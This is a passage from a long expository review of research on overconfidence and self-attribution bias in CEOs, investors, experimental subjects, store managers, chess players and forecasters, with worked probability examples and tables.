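Learning can also make returns fall from deal to deal. Aktas, de Bodt and Roll argued in a 2005 paper on hubris and learning in acquisitions that falling returns alone do not show overconfidence, because rational CEOs who learn from experience should produce them too. Suppose a target is worth $100 million to a CEO who is unsure of its value. On her first deal, she may offer only $90 million to leave room for mistakes. With practice, she may safely offer $97 million for a similar target and win more often. Her profit per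 deal falls from $10 million to $3 million because she has become better at valuing companies.

Both arguments explain why returns fall, but neither readily explains why they become negative. A sensible buyer stops when no worthwhile targets remain, and learning to value companies does not make her overpay. The average loss of 1.5% that Billett and Qian found on later deals is therefore stronger evidence of a mistake than the decline in returns. It does not prove self-attribution bias, because a CEO may also overpay in order to run a larger company.

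Investors' expectations make the figures harder to interpret. If investors think there is a 60% chance that a CEO will make another acquisition, and that it will cost shareholders 3%, the share price will already be 1.8% lower before she announces anything. It will fall by only about another 1.2% when she does, which understates the loss. A first acquisition may also lead investors to expect more, so that the price change reflects their opinion of the whole series. The difference between returns on first and later deals therefore does not directly measure how much worse the CEO's decisions became.

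Such expectations are realistic. *Revisiting Acquirer Returns*, a study of deals announced by American companies between 1988 and 2017, found that public information could predict which companies would make acquisitions up to five years in advance. Billett and Qian also found that share prices reflected expectations based on a CEO's past acquisitions.

Low returns are also an uncertain sign of overconfidence. *When Overconfident CEOs Deliver Higher Returns* (2026) argues that overconfident CEOs can earn more for shareholders during acquisition waves, when many companies are buying others at once. If so, researchers who look for overconfidence in bad deals will miss some of it, and will also mistake other causes of bad deals for overconfidence.

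Billett and Qian's study is more informative about success than about failure. CEOs whose acquisitions went badly were less likely to make another, but a record of deals cannot show why. Some may have lost confidence, while others may have lost their jobs or the support of their boards.

### Trading after gains

If successful investors become overconfident, they should trade more after they have made money. Daniel and Hirshleifer cite Statman, Thorley and Vorkink (2006), who found that trading in American shares tends to increase after months in which the market has risen. Griffin, Nardari and Stulz (2007) found the same pattern in many other countries. Annual turnover in American shares, which is the value of shares traded in a year divided by the value of all shares, exceeded 100% late in the boom of the 1920s. It fell during the 1930s and 1940s and rose sharply from the 1990s until the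 financial crisis of 2007–2008.

These studies infer confidence from trading, but trading increases in rising markets for many reasons besides investors having more money. Newcomers open accounts, and people like to sell shares that have gone up. Trading also became much cheaper in the 1990s, which could explain much of that decade's increase.

A correlation between returns and later trading does not show unequal learning either, because it would also appear if investors gained as much confidence after a good month as they lost after an equally bad one. A better test would compare the increase in trading after a market gain with the decrease after a loss of the same size. Even then, a difference might have other causes, since many people who dislike selling at a loss trade less when prices fall.

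Records of individual investors allow a more direct test of the theory, because they show who did well. Daniel and Hirshleifer describe two studies of people who were among the first to trade online. These investors tended to switch to online trading after unusually good results of their own, and they traded more actively afterwards. Success may have convinced them that they were good at trading. But switching also made trading easier, so they might have traded more even if their opinion of their ability had not changed.

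Grinblatt and Keloharju (2009) measured confidence directly, using a psychological test that all Finnish men took at age 19 or 20. Men who were overconfident on the test later traded more often. This supports the link between overconfidence and trading, but not the claim that success in the market creates overconfidence, because most of the men took the test before they had much of an investment record. Grinblatt and Keloharju also found that people who seek excitement trade more, so people may trade often for reasons unrelated to how skilled they think they are.

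### Asking investors about their skill

Hoffmann and Post (2014) surveyed clients of a discount broker and matched the answers with the clients' trading records. The higher an investor's recent returns, the more she agreed that her performance accurately reflected her investment skill. The market's return had no such effect.

The survey included people with low returns as well as high ones, so it covers both credit for success and blame for failure. People with poor results were less willing to accept them as a fair measure of their skill. The survey found no effect from the market's return, even though that return matters when judging skill. An investor who gains 15% when the market gains 15% has shown no skill, while one who gains 15% in a flat market may have shown some. Investors who do not make this comparison will credit themselves with gains that almost everyone made, which could help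 explain why trading increases after the market rises.

But an investor can give the answers Hoffmann and Post found without misjudging the evidence. Suppose she believes her skill is worth 3 percentage points a year above the market. Beating the market by 10 points would then be 7 points away from what she expected, while trailing it by 10 would be 13 points away. She can reasonably say that the good year reflects her skill more accurately. She may be wrong that she can beat the market, but the survey does not show whether she came to believe it by taking too much credit for earlier gains.

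The survey measured how investors explained their returns, but not how those explanations changed their confidence. Gloede and Menkhoff measured the German currency forecasters' confidence without asking them to explain their results.

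## What do experiments that control the feedback find?

Some experimenters have found that people give good news about their own ability more weight than bad news. Others have found that people weigh the two equally or give bad news more weight. All of them measured people's beliefs before and after feedback of known reliability, which researchers cannot do using the records of analysts and investors.

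### Measuring a change in belief

In a typical experiment, students take a quiz and each states the probability that she scored in the top half. She then gets a hint about whether she did, and knows how often such hints are right, for example three times in four. She states the probability again, and usually gets more hints, updating her answer after each one.

Researchers pay people in a way that rewards honest answers. *Good news and bad news are still news* (Coutts, 2018) describes a common method. Suppose a student says there is a 60% chance that she scored in the top half. The computer then draws a number from 0 to 100. If it draws a number above 60, such as 70, she gets that percent chance of a prize. If it draws a number below 60, she wins the prize only if she scored in the top half. If she believed 60% but exaggerated and said 80%, a draw of 70 would leave her with what she believes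 is a 60% chance of the prize instead of a 70% chance.

Among students with the same score, who gets good news depends only on luck. The hint also does not depend on what a student has just said. This avoids the problem with the forecasters' intervals, where stating a wider interval made a hit more likely.

The benchmark is easy to calculate. A hint that is right three times in four is three times as likely to be good if the student is in the top half. Good news should therefore multiply her odds by three, and bad news should divide them by three. From a starting belief of 50%, she should move to 75% or 25%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so researchers can estimate a regression:

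log odds after = δ × log odds before + β₁ × log 3 (if the news is good) − β₀ × log 3 (if the news is bad)

All three coefficients are 1 for an unbiased person. If β₁ is 0.5, one piece of good news moves her only half as far as it should. Asymmetry means that β₁ and β₀ differ. If β₁ is larger, she responds more strongly to good news than to bad. If both are below 1, she responds too little to all news, which researchers call conservatism. If δ is below 1, she treats her earlier belief as if it had been closer to 50%.

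In these terms, Gervais and Odean's trader with a γ of 2 has a β₁ of about 2.2 and a β₀ of 1.

### Two experiments in which good news counted for more

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people information about their intelligence and beauty relative to others. People's answers came fairly close to Bayes' rule after good news, but after bad news they were much harder to predict and did not reflect how strong the news was. People who received bad news were also reluctant to learn more about themselves, so outside a laboratory they might stop seeking such information. When the information was about something neutral, its direction made no difference.

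Möbius, Niederle and colleagues found a similar preference in *Managing Self-Confidence* (2022). Their participants judged whether they had scored in the top half on an intelligence test, using hints that were right three times in four. They gave substantially more weight to good news than to bad, but too little to both. Some of them later did the task on behalf of a robot, whose score had no bearing on their self-esteem. Both errors were much smaller in the robot task but did not vanish.

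Neither experiment found quite the error that Gervais and Odean assume, which is that traders give their successes too much weight. Eil and Rao's participants adjusted their beliefs fairly well after good news but badly after bad news, while those in the other experiment underreacted to both. If people underreact more to bad news than to good, their confidence can still drift upwards without their giving successes too much weight.

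### The same imbalance with dice

Coutts tested whether unequal weights are related to self-esteem. He had 326 students in New York judge four events and gave them three hints about each. The hints were right two times in three. One event was whether the student had scored in the top 15% on a quiz, though about 30% of the students judged another student's score instead of their own. Another was whether the student had guessed the average temperature on a past day to within five degrees Fahrenheit. The other two depended on dice rolled by a computer.

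| Event | Weight on a "yes" (β₁) | Weight on a "no" (β₀) |
|---|---|---|
| Own quiz score in the top 15% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Another student's score in the top 15% | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Temperature guess correct | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Result with two dice | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Result with four dice | 0.40 | 0.89 |

The students gave a "no" even more extra weight when it was about dice rather than their own ability, so the first two rows alone do not show that people are unusually hard on themselves. In about half of the cases, Coutts also offered them $80 if an event turned out to be true, and this made no difference.

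His experiment does not rule out a modest preference for good news. Students gave more weight to a "no" than to a "yes", by 0.19 when they had money or pride at stake and by 0.24 when they had neither. The difference is a relative advantage for good news of about 0.05, with a margin of error, implied by the reported p-value, of about 0.15 either way.

Interpreting the weights also requires δ, which was 0.91 over all events. The table shows how many percentage points a student would change her belief, as predicted from Coutts's estimates and under Bayes' rule.

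| Starting belief | Predicted rise after a "yes" | Unbiased rise | Predicted fall after a "no" | Unbiased fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.7 | 13.3 | 6.0 | 8.9 |
| 50% | 10.1 | 16.7 | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 8.9 | 12.8 | 13.3 |

After bad news, a student who starts at 80% lowers her belief by almost as much as Bayes' rule implies, but after good news she raises it by less than half as much as she should. A student who starts at 20% makes a slightly larger share of the correct rise than of the correct fall. About two-thirds of the starting beliefs were below 50%, so the imbalance largely cancelled out. The students' beliefs after the hints averaged 33.8%, compared with 32.5% under Bayes' rule, so on average they ended slightly too hopeful, although the regression suggests that they gave more weight to bad news.

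Coutts thinks the mix of hints may explain why experimenters disagree. The events in his experiment were unlikely, so 63% of the hints were "no", and students tended to discount whichever answer they had seen less often. In the last round, students who had received one "yes" and two "no"s gave the "yes" a weight of 0.31 and the "no" a weight of 0.97. Those with two "yes"s and one "no" gave the "yes" a weight of 0.86 and the "no" a weight of 0.56.

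The order of the hints also mattered. Among students who had received one "yes" and one "no" before the last round, those who got the "no" first gave a further "no" more weight than a further "yes" (1.11 against 0.79). Those who got the "yes" first gave both the same weight (0.83). Early results also mattered in the coin-tossing study, where early wins made students think they were skilled, but here a bad start had the clearer effect.

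Good and bad news were about equally common in the two experiments that found a preference for good news. In an experiment Ertac published in 2011, good news was rarer and people gave more weight to bad news. So how common each kind of news was could explain why Ertac and Coutts found the opposite of the other two experiments. It explains the preference for good news less well, since an even mix should have produced no preference.

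Results may also depend on how researchers treat answers that move the wrong way. A student who thinks better of herself after hearing bad news is the clearest example of bias, but she is hard to distinguish from one who misunderstood the question. Coutts excluded such answers, 4.8% of the total, from his main analysis. He notes that Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele found no asymmetry in a 2018 experiment until they took these answers into account, and then found a preference for good news.

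In *Belief updating*, Barron (2020) tested whether people give more weight to good news about money than to bad. Participants judged which of two urns a computer was drawing balls from, and stood to gain £10 if it was the winning urn. Barron varied their starting beliefs over a wide range and gave them roughly equal amounts of good and bad news. They did not give the good news more weight. Wanting something to be true is therefore not enough to produce the bias, at least for small sums. The experiment is weaker evidence about traders' opinions of their own skill, because nobody's ability affected the draws.

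### Someone else to blame

All of these experiments test how people update their beliefs, but none tests attribution in the economists' sense. A student who gets a bad hint about her quiz score can only believe it or doubt it. She has no teammate or market to blame, and the researchers do not ask why she thinks the news was bad.

In the main experiment of *What to Blame?* (Coutts, Gerhards and Murad, 2024), feedback depended on both a participant's own ability and a teammate's, so participants could credit or blame the teammate for it. The experiment tests attribution because participants stated their beliefs about both abilities.

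In a simplified example, a participant thinks she and her teammate each have a 50% chance of being good at the quiz. A team of two good players has a 90% chance of a favourable report, a mixed team 50%, and a team of two poor players 10%. The report is unfavourable.

| How she responds | Belief that she is good | Belief that her teammate is good |
|---|---|---|
| Without bias | 30% | 30% |
| By shifting blame to her teammate | 45% | 15% |
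| By discounting bad news | 45% | 45% |

If a researcher asked her only about her own ability, the last two rows would look the same, at 45%. She protects her self-image by blaming someone else only in the second row.

The participants' behavior was closer to the third row. Coutts and colleagues presented an early version of the project, *No one to blame*, in 2018. They reported that people gave too little weight to negative feedback "without attribution to either teammate". The researchers therefore rejected the idea that people shift the blame elsewhere, although participants were overconfident and took too much credit for positive feedback.

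*New study shows how we distort our beliefs about others for convenience* (2024), a University of Portsmouth summary of the published study, describes the same pattern among 426 students. Those with a human teammate gave more weight to positive than to negative feedback when judging both themselves and the teammate. As a result, they were later slow to swap the teammate for a randomly chosen one. In the summary's example, an unbiased participant would exchange a teammate with a 30% chance of being good for a stranger with a 50% chance. A participant who discounts bad news would put the teammate's chance at 45% and see a gain of only 5 points.

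In a follow-up experiment, the researchers replaced the teammate with a random quantity presented as a virtual robot. The bias disappeared, and people judged their own performance more accurately. A further experiment confirmed that people distorted their beliefs more when results came from human actions.

This fits poorly with the claim that people blame failure on luck, since they learned without bias when the other cause was chance. It is unclear which condition better resembles a trader's situation, because her results depend on both luck and other investors' decisions, and she may think of the market as either chance or the choices of other people.

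### Judging whether skill or chance is at work

Players in the mole game had to say what caused their results, so Okamoto and colleagues could observe attribution directly. They tested 66 people and analysed 51, leaving out those who did no better than guessing or who always gave the same confidence rating. Across all 66, players correctly judged whether skill or chance was determining their results about 65% of the time.

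Good feedback affected these judgements more than bad feedback did. Part of this effect was a simple tendency to answer "skill" after a good result. But the players also gave more weight to good feedback that did not match how well they thought they had aimed. The researchers' model treats such a mismatch as evidence of chance, so players who scored after what felt like a poor hit were more inclined to suspect luck, which works against taking credit for success. The model's fit worsened most when the researchers removed the players' inflated view of their own aim, so that view seems to explain more of the bias than unequal weights do.

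Some of the preference for "skill" after good feedback was justified. Feedback was good 56% of the time when skill determined it and 50% of the time when chance did. If skill and chance were equally common, an unbiased player who knew nothing else should put the probability of skill at 53% after good feedback and 47% after bad.

The players also rated how confident they were in each judgement. Good feedback made them more confident. They were also more confident overall when the feedback was random than when it depended on skill, and this difference came from the rounds with bad feedback. When bad feedback depended on skill, their confidence was a particularly poor guide to whether they had judged the cause correctly. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that the bias made people overconfident in blaming external causes, but not in crediting themselves.

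This is confidence about what caused a result, and a player can be certain that chance affected the result without thinking any better of her aim. In the researchers' model, each player's view of her aim stays fixed for the whole game, so the model cannot show whether that view improved with each success. The game provides good evidence that people's explanations are biased, but it does not show whether such explanations make people more confident in their ability.

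### How researchers can find a preference that is not there

Shah and colleagues thought the apparent preference for good news in experiments on personal risk was a statistical artefact. They pointed out that those experiments can mislabel the news. Suppose a non-smoker thinks that the average person has a 20% risk of a disease and that her own risk is 10%. She learns that the average is 15%. This is good news, because people in general are safer than she thought, and she should lower her estimate of her own risk to about 7%. But researchers who compare the 15% with her original 10% will record it as bad news, and will mistake her correct response for growing more hopeful after bad news.

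Shah and colleagues simulated people who followed the rules of probability and showed that the usual analysis could make them look optimistic. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux asked people what they thought the average was, which avoids mislabelling good and bad news but still requires a benchmark. Experiments on ability also avoid the mislabelling, since a hint that a student is in the top half is good news whatever she believed before.

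Habit can create a false preference in another kind of experiment, where people repeatedly choose between two options and see what their choice pays. Researchers infer how people learn from what they choose, using a rule such as

new value = old value + α × (payoff − old value)

They estimate one learning rate (α) for results that are better than expected and another for results that are worse. Suppose a player values both options at 0.5 and has a learning rate of 0.3 for either kind of result. She picks the left option and gets nothing, so its value falls to 0.35. She now has reason to switch, but picks the left option again out of habit. An analyst who ignores habit will conclude that the option's value hardly fell, and that she learns little from worse-than-expected results.

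Researchers usually try to solve this by adding a habit term to the model. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran show in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?* that this does not fully work. They took data from ten published experiments and estimated how strong each participant's habits would be if that person learned equally from good and bad results. They then simulated people with those habits and equal learning, and analysed the simulated choices with the model that allows for both habits and unequal learning. In nearly every experiment, the analysis showed more learning from good results than from bad ones, although the simulated people learned equally from both.

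The model's error arose partly because each person had made too few choices to separate habit from learning. The standard fitting method also assumes in advance that strong habits are unlikely, so it attributes some of the repetition to unequal learning. Vidal-Perez and colleagues calculated how large a false preference for good results could arise from habit alone, and tested the real data against that figure. Several experiments no longer showed a clear preference, but others still did, as did the ten combined.

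That combined result is fairly good evidence that people learn more from outcomes that confirm their choices. But it concerns how people learn the value of the options, and a player can learn too little from a bad payoff without forming any opinion of her own skill. Studies of real investors could have the same problem, since someone who keeps the same strategy after a loss may be following a habit rather than blaming bad luck.

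Experiments that ask for beliefs directly are less exposed to this error, but their participants also repeat their previous answers. In Coutts's experiment, 41% of the answers were the same as the one before. If people repeat an answer equally often after good and bad news, they will seem to learn too slowly from both, without seeming to favor either kind of news.

### How unequal the weights would have to be

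On balance, the experiments support the idea that people give more weight to good news about themselves than to bad news in some settings, but not in general. The best evidence linking this preference to self-esteem comes from three projects in which it weakened or disappeared when the researchers replaced the person or a human teammate with something neutral. Coutts found no such difference, and Ertac found that people gave more weight to bad news. The evidence that people protect their confidence by blaming luck is even weaker.

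Even a clear preference for good news need not make someone permanently overconfident. Suppose a student in the bottom half gives good news a weight of 0.6 and bad news a weight of 0.4, and keeps her earlier belief intact between hints (δ = 1). If the hints are right three times in four, she will receive about three bad ones for every good one. Those four hints should move her belief as far as two bad hints at full weight (3 − 1 = 2), but they move it only 0.6 as far as one (3 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.6). She therefore learns that she is in the bottom half at 30% of the proper speed. With a weight of 0.5 on both kinds of news, she would learn at 50% of the proper speed, so conservatism accounts for most of the lost speed.

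For her confidence to keep growing, she would have to give good news more than three times the weight of bad news. As in Gervais and Odean's model, the threshold is lower when results are weak evidence of skill. If the hints were right only 55% of the time, the threshold would be 1.22, which is below her ratio of 1.5. A preference for good news that only slows learning in a laboratory could therefore mislead a trader indefinitely, if she weighs weak evidence as unequally as strong evidence.

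## What else could keep people overconfident?

A trader can correctly weigh the results she considers and still become overconfident if she forgets some of her failures or never counts them. She can also start out overconfident and lose that overconfidence slowly. Some people look overconfident even when they have judged the evidence correctly. Each of these explanations predicts something that self-attribution bias does not.

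### Remembering successes better than failures

If the trader from the earlier example, who succeeds in six of her first ten periods, forgets two of her four failures, she will think she has succeeded in six of eight. Using the same success rates as before (90% for high ability and 50% for low), she puts her expected ability at 0.73, while her full record supports only 0.52. She overestimates her ability even though she correctly judges every result she remembers. If a low-ability trader remembers all her successes but fewer than about 37% of her failures, and doesn't suspect her memory, she never learns her true ability and instead becomes more certain over time that it is high.

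Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2023), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, looked for this process in 239 managers at a chain of food and beverage shops. Every quarter the company ranks its managers, pays bonuses by rank and sends everyone the full ranking. In late 2015 the researchers asked managers which fifth of the next ranking they would be in, and paid about $22 for a correct answer. For 77 managers with long enough records, they compared the answer with a statistical forecast based on the manager's previous results. Of these, 48% predicted a higher fifth than the forecast and 21% a lower one. A similar comparison that included less experienced managers found about as much overconfidence, so experience did not seem to reduce it.

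The researchers also asked managers to recall a rank they had received about two months earlier, and paid $1.50 for an answer within ten places of the truth. Of the managers, 56% remembered a rank that was too good by more than ten places, and 24% one that was too bad. The managers who had done best remembered their ranks quite accurately. Managers with flattering memories were about 20 percentage points more likely to be overconfident about the next ranking.

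This link doesn't prove that bad memory caused the overconfidence. A manager who has forgotten her rank has to guess, and if she thinks highly of herself she will guess high. Self-attribution bias may also help people forget, since someone who blamed a bad quarter on luck has less reason to remember it.

Huffman and colleagues then modelled managers who use the rules of probability to learn from the ranks they remember. Compared with this model's predictions, 24% of managers were overconfident and 23% were underconfident. Compared with the predictions of a model with perfect memory, 45% were overconfident and 26% were underconfident. The first model fitted better partly because the researchers gave each manager whichever kind of memory best fitted that manager's prediction. But it still fitted better than the perfect-memory model when they gave every manager the same kind of memory.

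Researchers could distinguish forgetting from self-attribution bias by checking when overconfidence appears. A trader who makes excuses for a failure should be overconfident as soon as she has explained it, while one who forgets failures should judge her ability about right at first and become overconfident later. Huffman and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Zimmermann (2020) in which people accurately remembered feedback on a test of cognitive ability immediately after receiving it, but not a month later. Researchers could also show people their full records before asking how good they are. This should correct overconfidence caused by forgetting, but not by excuses.

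### Counting only the shares one has sold

Terrance Odean, who co-wrote the 2001 model, also helped develop the idea that investors judge themselves only by the shares they have sold, which are mostly winners. Suppose a trader buys ten shares, and five rise and five fall. She sells four winners and one loser. If she counts only those sales, she has four successes and one failure, and puts her expected ability at 0.77 instead of 0.50.

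Gödker and colleagues surveyed clients of a Dutch bank in July 2020 and matched 1,479 of them with their trading records. They asked each investor what percentage of the bank's other private investors had earned a higher return in 2019. They also calculated each investor's net gains, the number of shares sold at a gain minus the number sold at a loss. After adjusting for the performance of investors' whole portfolios, they found that each additional net gain was associated with a self-ranking 0.36 percentile points higher. Among the 415 investors who reported selling any shares, each net gain they remembered was associated with a self-ranking 0.63 points higher.

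These effects are small. The investors averaged 0.88 net gains in the year, which at 0.36 points each would raise their self-ranking by about a third of a point. As a group, they were also barely overconfident, since they placed themselves at the 55.7th percentile on average and were actually at the 54.7th. The researchers reply that people learn from many years of sales, so one year's sales understate the effect. They also acknowledge that wanting to think well of themselves could lead investors both to sell winners and to rank themselves highly.

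To rule this out, they ran experiments in which a computer did the selling. In the first, 301 Americans chose five shares from a list of 20, knowing that five on the list were more likely to rise than fall. In each period the computer sold one of their shares and they chose a replacement. For some participants, picked at random, it sold a share that had risen whenever there was one, and for the others it sold one that had fallen. Everyone could see how their unsold shares were doing, and their pay depended on those shares too.

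After two rounds, participants estimated their chance of finishing in the top half of a group of ten if they played again. The average estimate was 59% among people whose winning shares the computer had sold, and 47% among people whose losing shares it had sold. Both groups had chosen almost exactly the same number of good shares. The result held when the researchers told participants which shares the computer would sell. Across three experiments with 1,208 people, the averages were 60.7% and 44.7%.

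Self-attribution bias alone cannot explain this 16-point difference, because both groups had equally good results and differed only in which shares the computer sold. The bias may still have affected both groups. The experiments had no third group with a balanced mix of sales, so they cannot show whether selling winners raised confidence more than selling losers lowered it.

The difference also affected what people did. In the second experiment, participants could afterwards buy up to six risky shares, and someone who chose well and did not mind risk would have bought three. Those whose winners the computer had sold were 13 percentage points more likely to buy more than three, or 9 points after adjustment for their earlier choices, sex and results. Selling winners can therefore make investors more confident, and in real markets it can also reduce their returns. Odean estimated in 1998 that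 the winners private investors sold beat the losers they kept by 3.4% over the next year.

If this explanation is right, investors who start using automatic orders to sell their losing shares should become less overconfident, even if their total returns stay the same. If self-attribution bias is the cause instead, their overconfidence should not fall. People can count selectively only when they can leave results open, as investors do by holding on to losing shares. Forecasters cannot do this because every forecast comes due, so selective counting cannot explain the narrow intervals of the German forecasters or the American finance chiefs.

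In an earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, Gödker and colleagues emphasized memory more. They reported that the Dutch investors remembered selling more winners than they had, but remembered their losing sales about correctly. An investor's record can therefore seem better to her than it is, both because she sells mostly winners and because she remembers selling more of them than she did.

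### Starting out overconfident

In Hestermann and Le Yaouanq's model, overconfidence comes first and produces the flattering explanations. Suppose a manager and an employee work on a project. It succeeds 80% of the time if both are skilled, 50% if only one is, and 20% if neither is. The employee has a 50% chance of being skilled. A confident manager thinks she herself is 90% likely to be skilled, while a cautious one thinks she is 50% likely to be. Both managers follow the rules of probability.

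| | Confident manager: herself | Confident manager: employee | Cautious manager: herself | Cautious manager: employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the project | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After a success | 94% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| After a failure | 83% | 30% | 35% | 35% |

After a failure, the confident manager thinks that the employee is probably unskilled and that she herself probably isn't. After a success, she is surer of her own skill than of the employee's. She seems to be taking credit for successes and blaming the employee for failures.

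Her opinion of herself still rises by only 4 points after a success and falls by 7 after a failure. So a group of overconfident managers should become less confident on average after their first project, while self-attribution bias would make a group that started with correct beliefs more confident.

However, the manager's overconfidence may never disappear. Suppose she is unskilled, the employee is skilled, and they work together for many years. Their projects succeed half the time, so she learns that exactly one of them is skilled and predicts their success rate correctly. But she can't tell from the results which one is skilled, so she remains 90% sure that it is her.

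If she regularly gets a new employee, she will eventually notice that only 35% of her projects succeed, and she can no longer blame each employee in turn. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq therefore predict that overconfidence lasts in stable surroundings and fades in changing ones. If she had a strong self-attribution bias, she would stay overconfident despite the changes, because she would find a new excuse for each failure. Nearly half of the store managers in the memory study had moved to a different store at least once, so comparing them with those who had stayed would be a useful test.

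In the model, overconfident people also become dissatisfied with their surroundings too easily, so they move on and learn the truth about themselves. Underconfident people give their surroundings too much credit, so they stay where they are and may never find out how good they are. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq conclude that underconfidence can last longer than overconfidence, and suggest that researchers rarely find it because unconfident people avoid demanding careers.

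The model also predicts how people judge others. Suppose a teacher blames a pupil's poor results on the pupil, then learns that another teacher also failed with the same pupil. If she is reasoning honestly, she should excuse the other teacher too. Someone who only wants to protect her self-image doesn't need to be so consistent.

Some evidence suggests that explanations follow from confidence in this way. In the mole game, players' inflated view of their own aim explained more of their bias than unequal weighting of good and bad feedback did. But APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* describes research by Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning in which complete beginners were not overconfident at first and became strikingly so after a little experience. This fits the early peak in Gervais and Odean's model better, though it could also have other causes, such as beginners reading too much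 into a few early results.

### When overconfidence is only apparent

People can misjudge themselves without any bias if they have too little information, which is how Moore and Healy explained their quiz results. Their theory predicts that people who do surprisingly well should underestimate their scores and people who do surprisingly badly should overestimate them, which is nearly the opposite of what self-attribution bias predicts. These errors should also disappear once people learn their scores, so the theory cannot explain why someone overrates a skill she has already measured accurately.

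Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra showed in 2011 that most people can also reasonably believe they are better than average. Suppose 50 of 100 traders are good and 50 are poor. All the good ones pass a test, and so do 30 of the poor ones. Each of the 80 who passed has a 62.5% chance of being good, so all 80 can reasonably say they are probably in the better half.

Researchers can detect a real error by asking people for the probability that they are above average, but not by counting how many think they are. The 80 who passed should say 62.5% and the 20 who failed should say 0%, which averages 50% across the group. Self-attribution bias would push that average above 50%.

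A third of the store managers predicted that they would finish in the top fifth, and the same objection applies to that figure. Huffman and colleagues answered it partly by comparing each prediction with the manager's past ranks. Managers might also have known things that the ranks did not show, such as a coming change in local trade, so the researchers estimated what private information would best justify the predictions. Even allowing for such information, 43% of managers were overconfident and 25% underconfident. Private information could not explain much because past ranks already revealed a lot about each manager, and because accurate information that raises some managers' expectations must lower others'.

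### Chess players and political forecasters

Most of these explanations apply less well to tournament chess. A player's public rating includes her losses, so she doesn't have to remember them. She also faces many different opponents, so she can't keep blaming the same one. Yet the players described earlier overrated themselves by 89 points on average. The weakest players overestimated themselves most and the top players were well calibrated, according to *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* reports that about 60% of players thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high.

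A few of the players who thought they were underrated were probably right, because ratings lag behind players who are improving quickly, but most did not reach the strength they claimed within a year. Chance may explain part of the difference in overconfidence between weak and strong players, since some ratings are low because of a run of bad luck. It cannot explain the average error of 89 points, because luck should make ratings too high about as often as too low.

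Even a weak self-attribution bias could produce an error of this size. A player 89 points stronger than her opponent should score about 62.5%, compared with 50% against an equal. These rates are close together, so in Gervais and Odean's model (ignoring draws), a player who overweights each win by more than about 7% may never learn that she is not the stronger player. This assumes that she judges herself by her games and ignores her rating. But a player might also overrate herself because she thinks her best games show her true strength, and we can't tell which explanation is right by comparing ratings with self-ratings.

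Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in tournaments*, compared chess with poker, where luck matters more and players know less about their opponents. Players of both games overestimated how well they would do relative to others. The poker players' forecasts were otherwise random guesses, while the chess players' forecasts had some predictive value. Better information seems to have improved the forecasts without removing the optimism.

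Political forecasters did much better. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) studied 2,860 volunteers who gave probabilities for 344 questions over three years, such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election. They were 65.4% confident on average and right 63.3% of the time. Their main weakness was complete certainty. Forecasts made with 100% confidence came true only 84% of the time, though they were fewer than 8% of all forecasts.

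The forecasters' overconfidence fell from 2.0 percentage points in the first month to 0.3 in the last. It should have grown if they had taken too much credit for their successes. People with three years' experience were also about as well calibrated as people with one. Feedback doesn't seem to explain the forecasters' good calibration, because they had it from the start.

Several other features of the tournament may have reduced overconfidence. It scored forecasts with a rule that rewards honest probabilities, and forecasters had to consider every possible outcome. The researchers randomly assigned some people to an hour of training, to a team, or to both. Overconfidence was 4.3 points among untrained people working alone, 2.0 among trained people working alone and 0.7 among trained people in teams. The volunteers were also unusual, since about a quarter had doctorates.

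Chess players get clearer feedback than these forecasters did, but their self-assessments were much less accurate. One likely reason is that the chess players judged their own strength, while the forecasters judged events that had little to do with them. When Moore and colleagues asked the forecasters in the second year to rate their expertise relative to one another, the forecasters were too modest, averaging 2.44 on a five-point scale where the true average had to be 3. The tournament is therefore good evidence that experience need not make people overprecise, but weaker evidence about how success affects their opinion of their own skill.

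### How the mechanisms can combine

Most of these mechanisms can work together. The table adds one error at a time to the example of the trader who bought five winners and five losers.

| How she judges herself | Successes and failures counted | Expected ability |
|---|---|---|
| By all ten shares | 5 and 5 | 0.50 |
| Only by the shares she has sold | 4 and 1 | 0.77 |
| She also forgets the one loss | 4 and 0 | 0.87 |
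| She also gives each success double weight (γ = 2) | 4 and 0 | 0.90 |

Self-attribution bias adds only 0.03 here because the other two errors have already brought her close to the maximum of 0.90. If she had counted and remembered all ten results, the bias would have added about 0.06. Its effect depends on the other errors, so researchers cannot give each mechanism a fixed share of a person's overconfidence.

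The mechanisms can also work at different stages. People who choose whatever looks best to them may start out overconfident. If they hold that belief too firmly, they will be slow to give it up. Their confidence then makes bad luck seem a reasonable explanation for failure, and failures they have explained away may be easier to forget.

Researchers could separate some of these causes by showing a trader her complete record, including the shares she still holds, before asking about her skill. Forgetting and selective counting should then have little effect. Any remaining overconfidence would have to come from how she weighed her results or from what she believed at the start.
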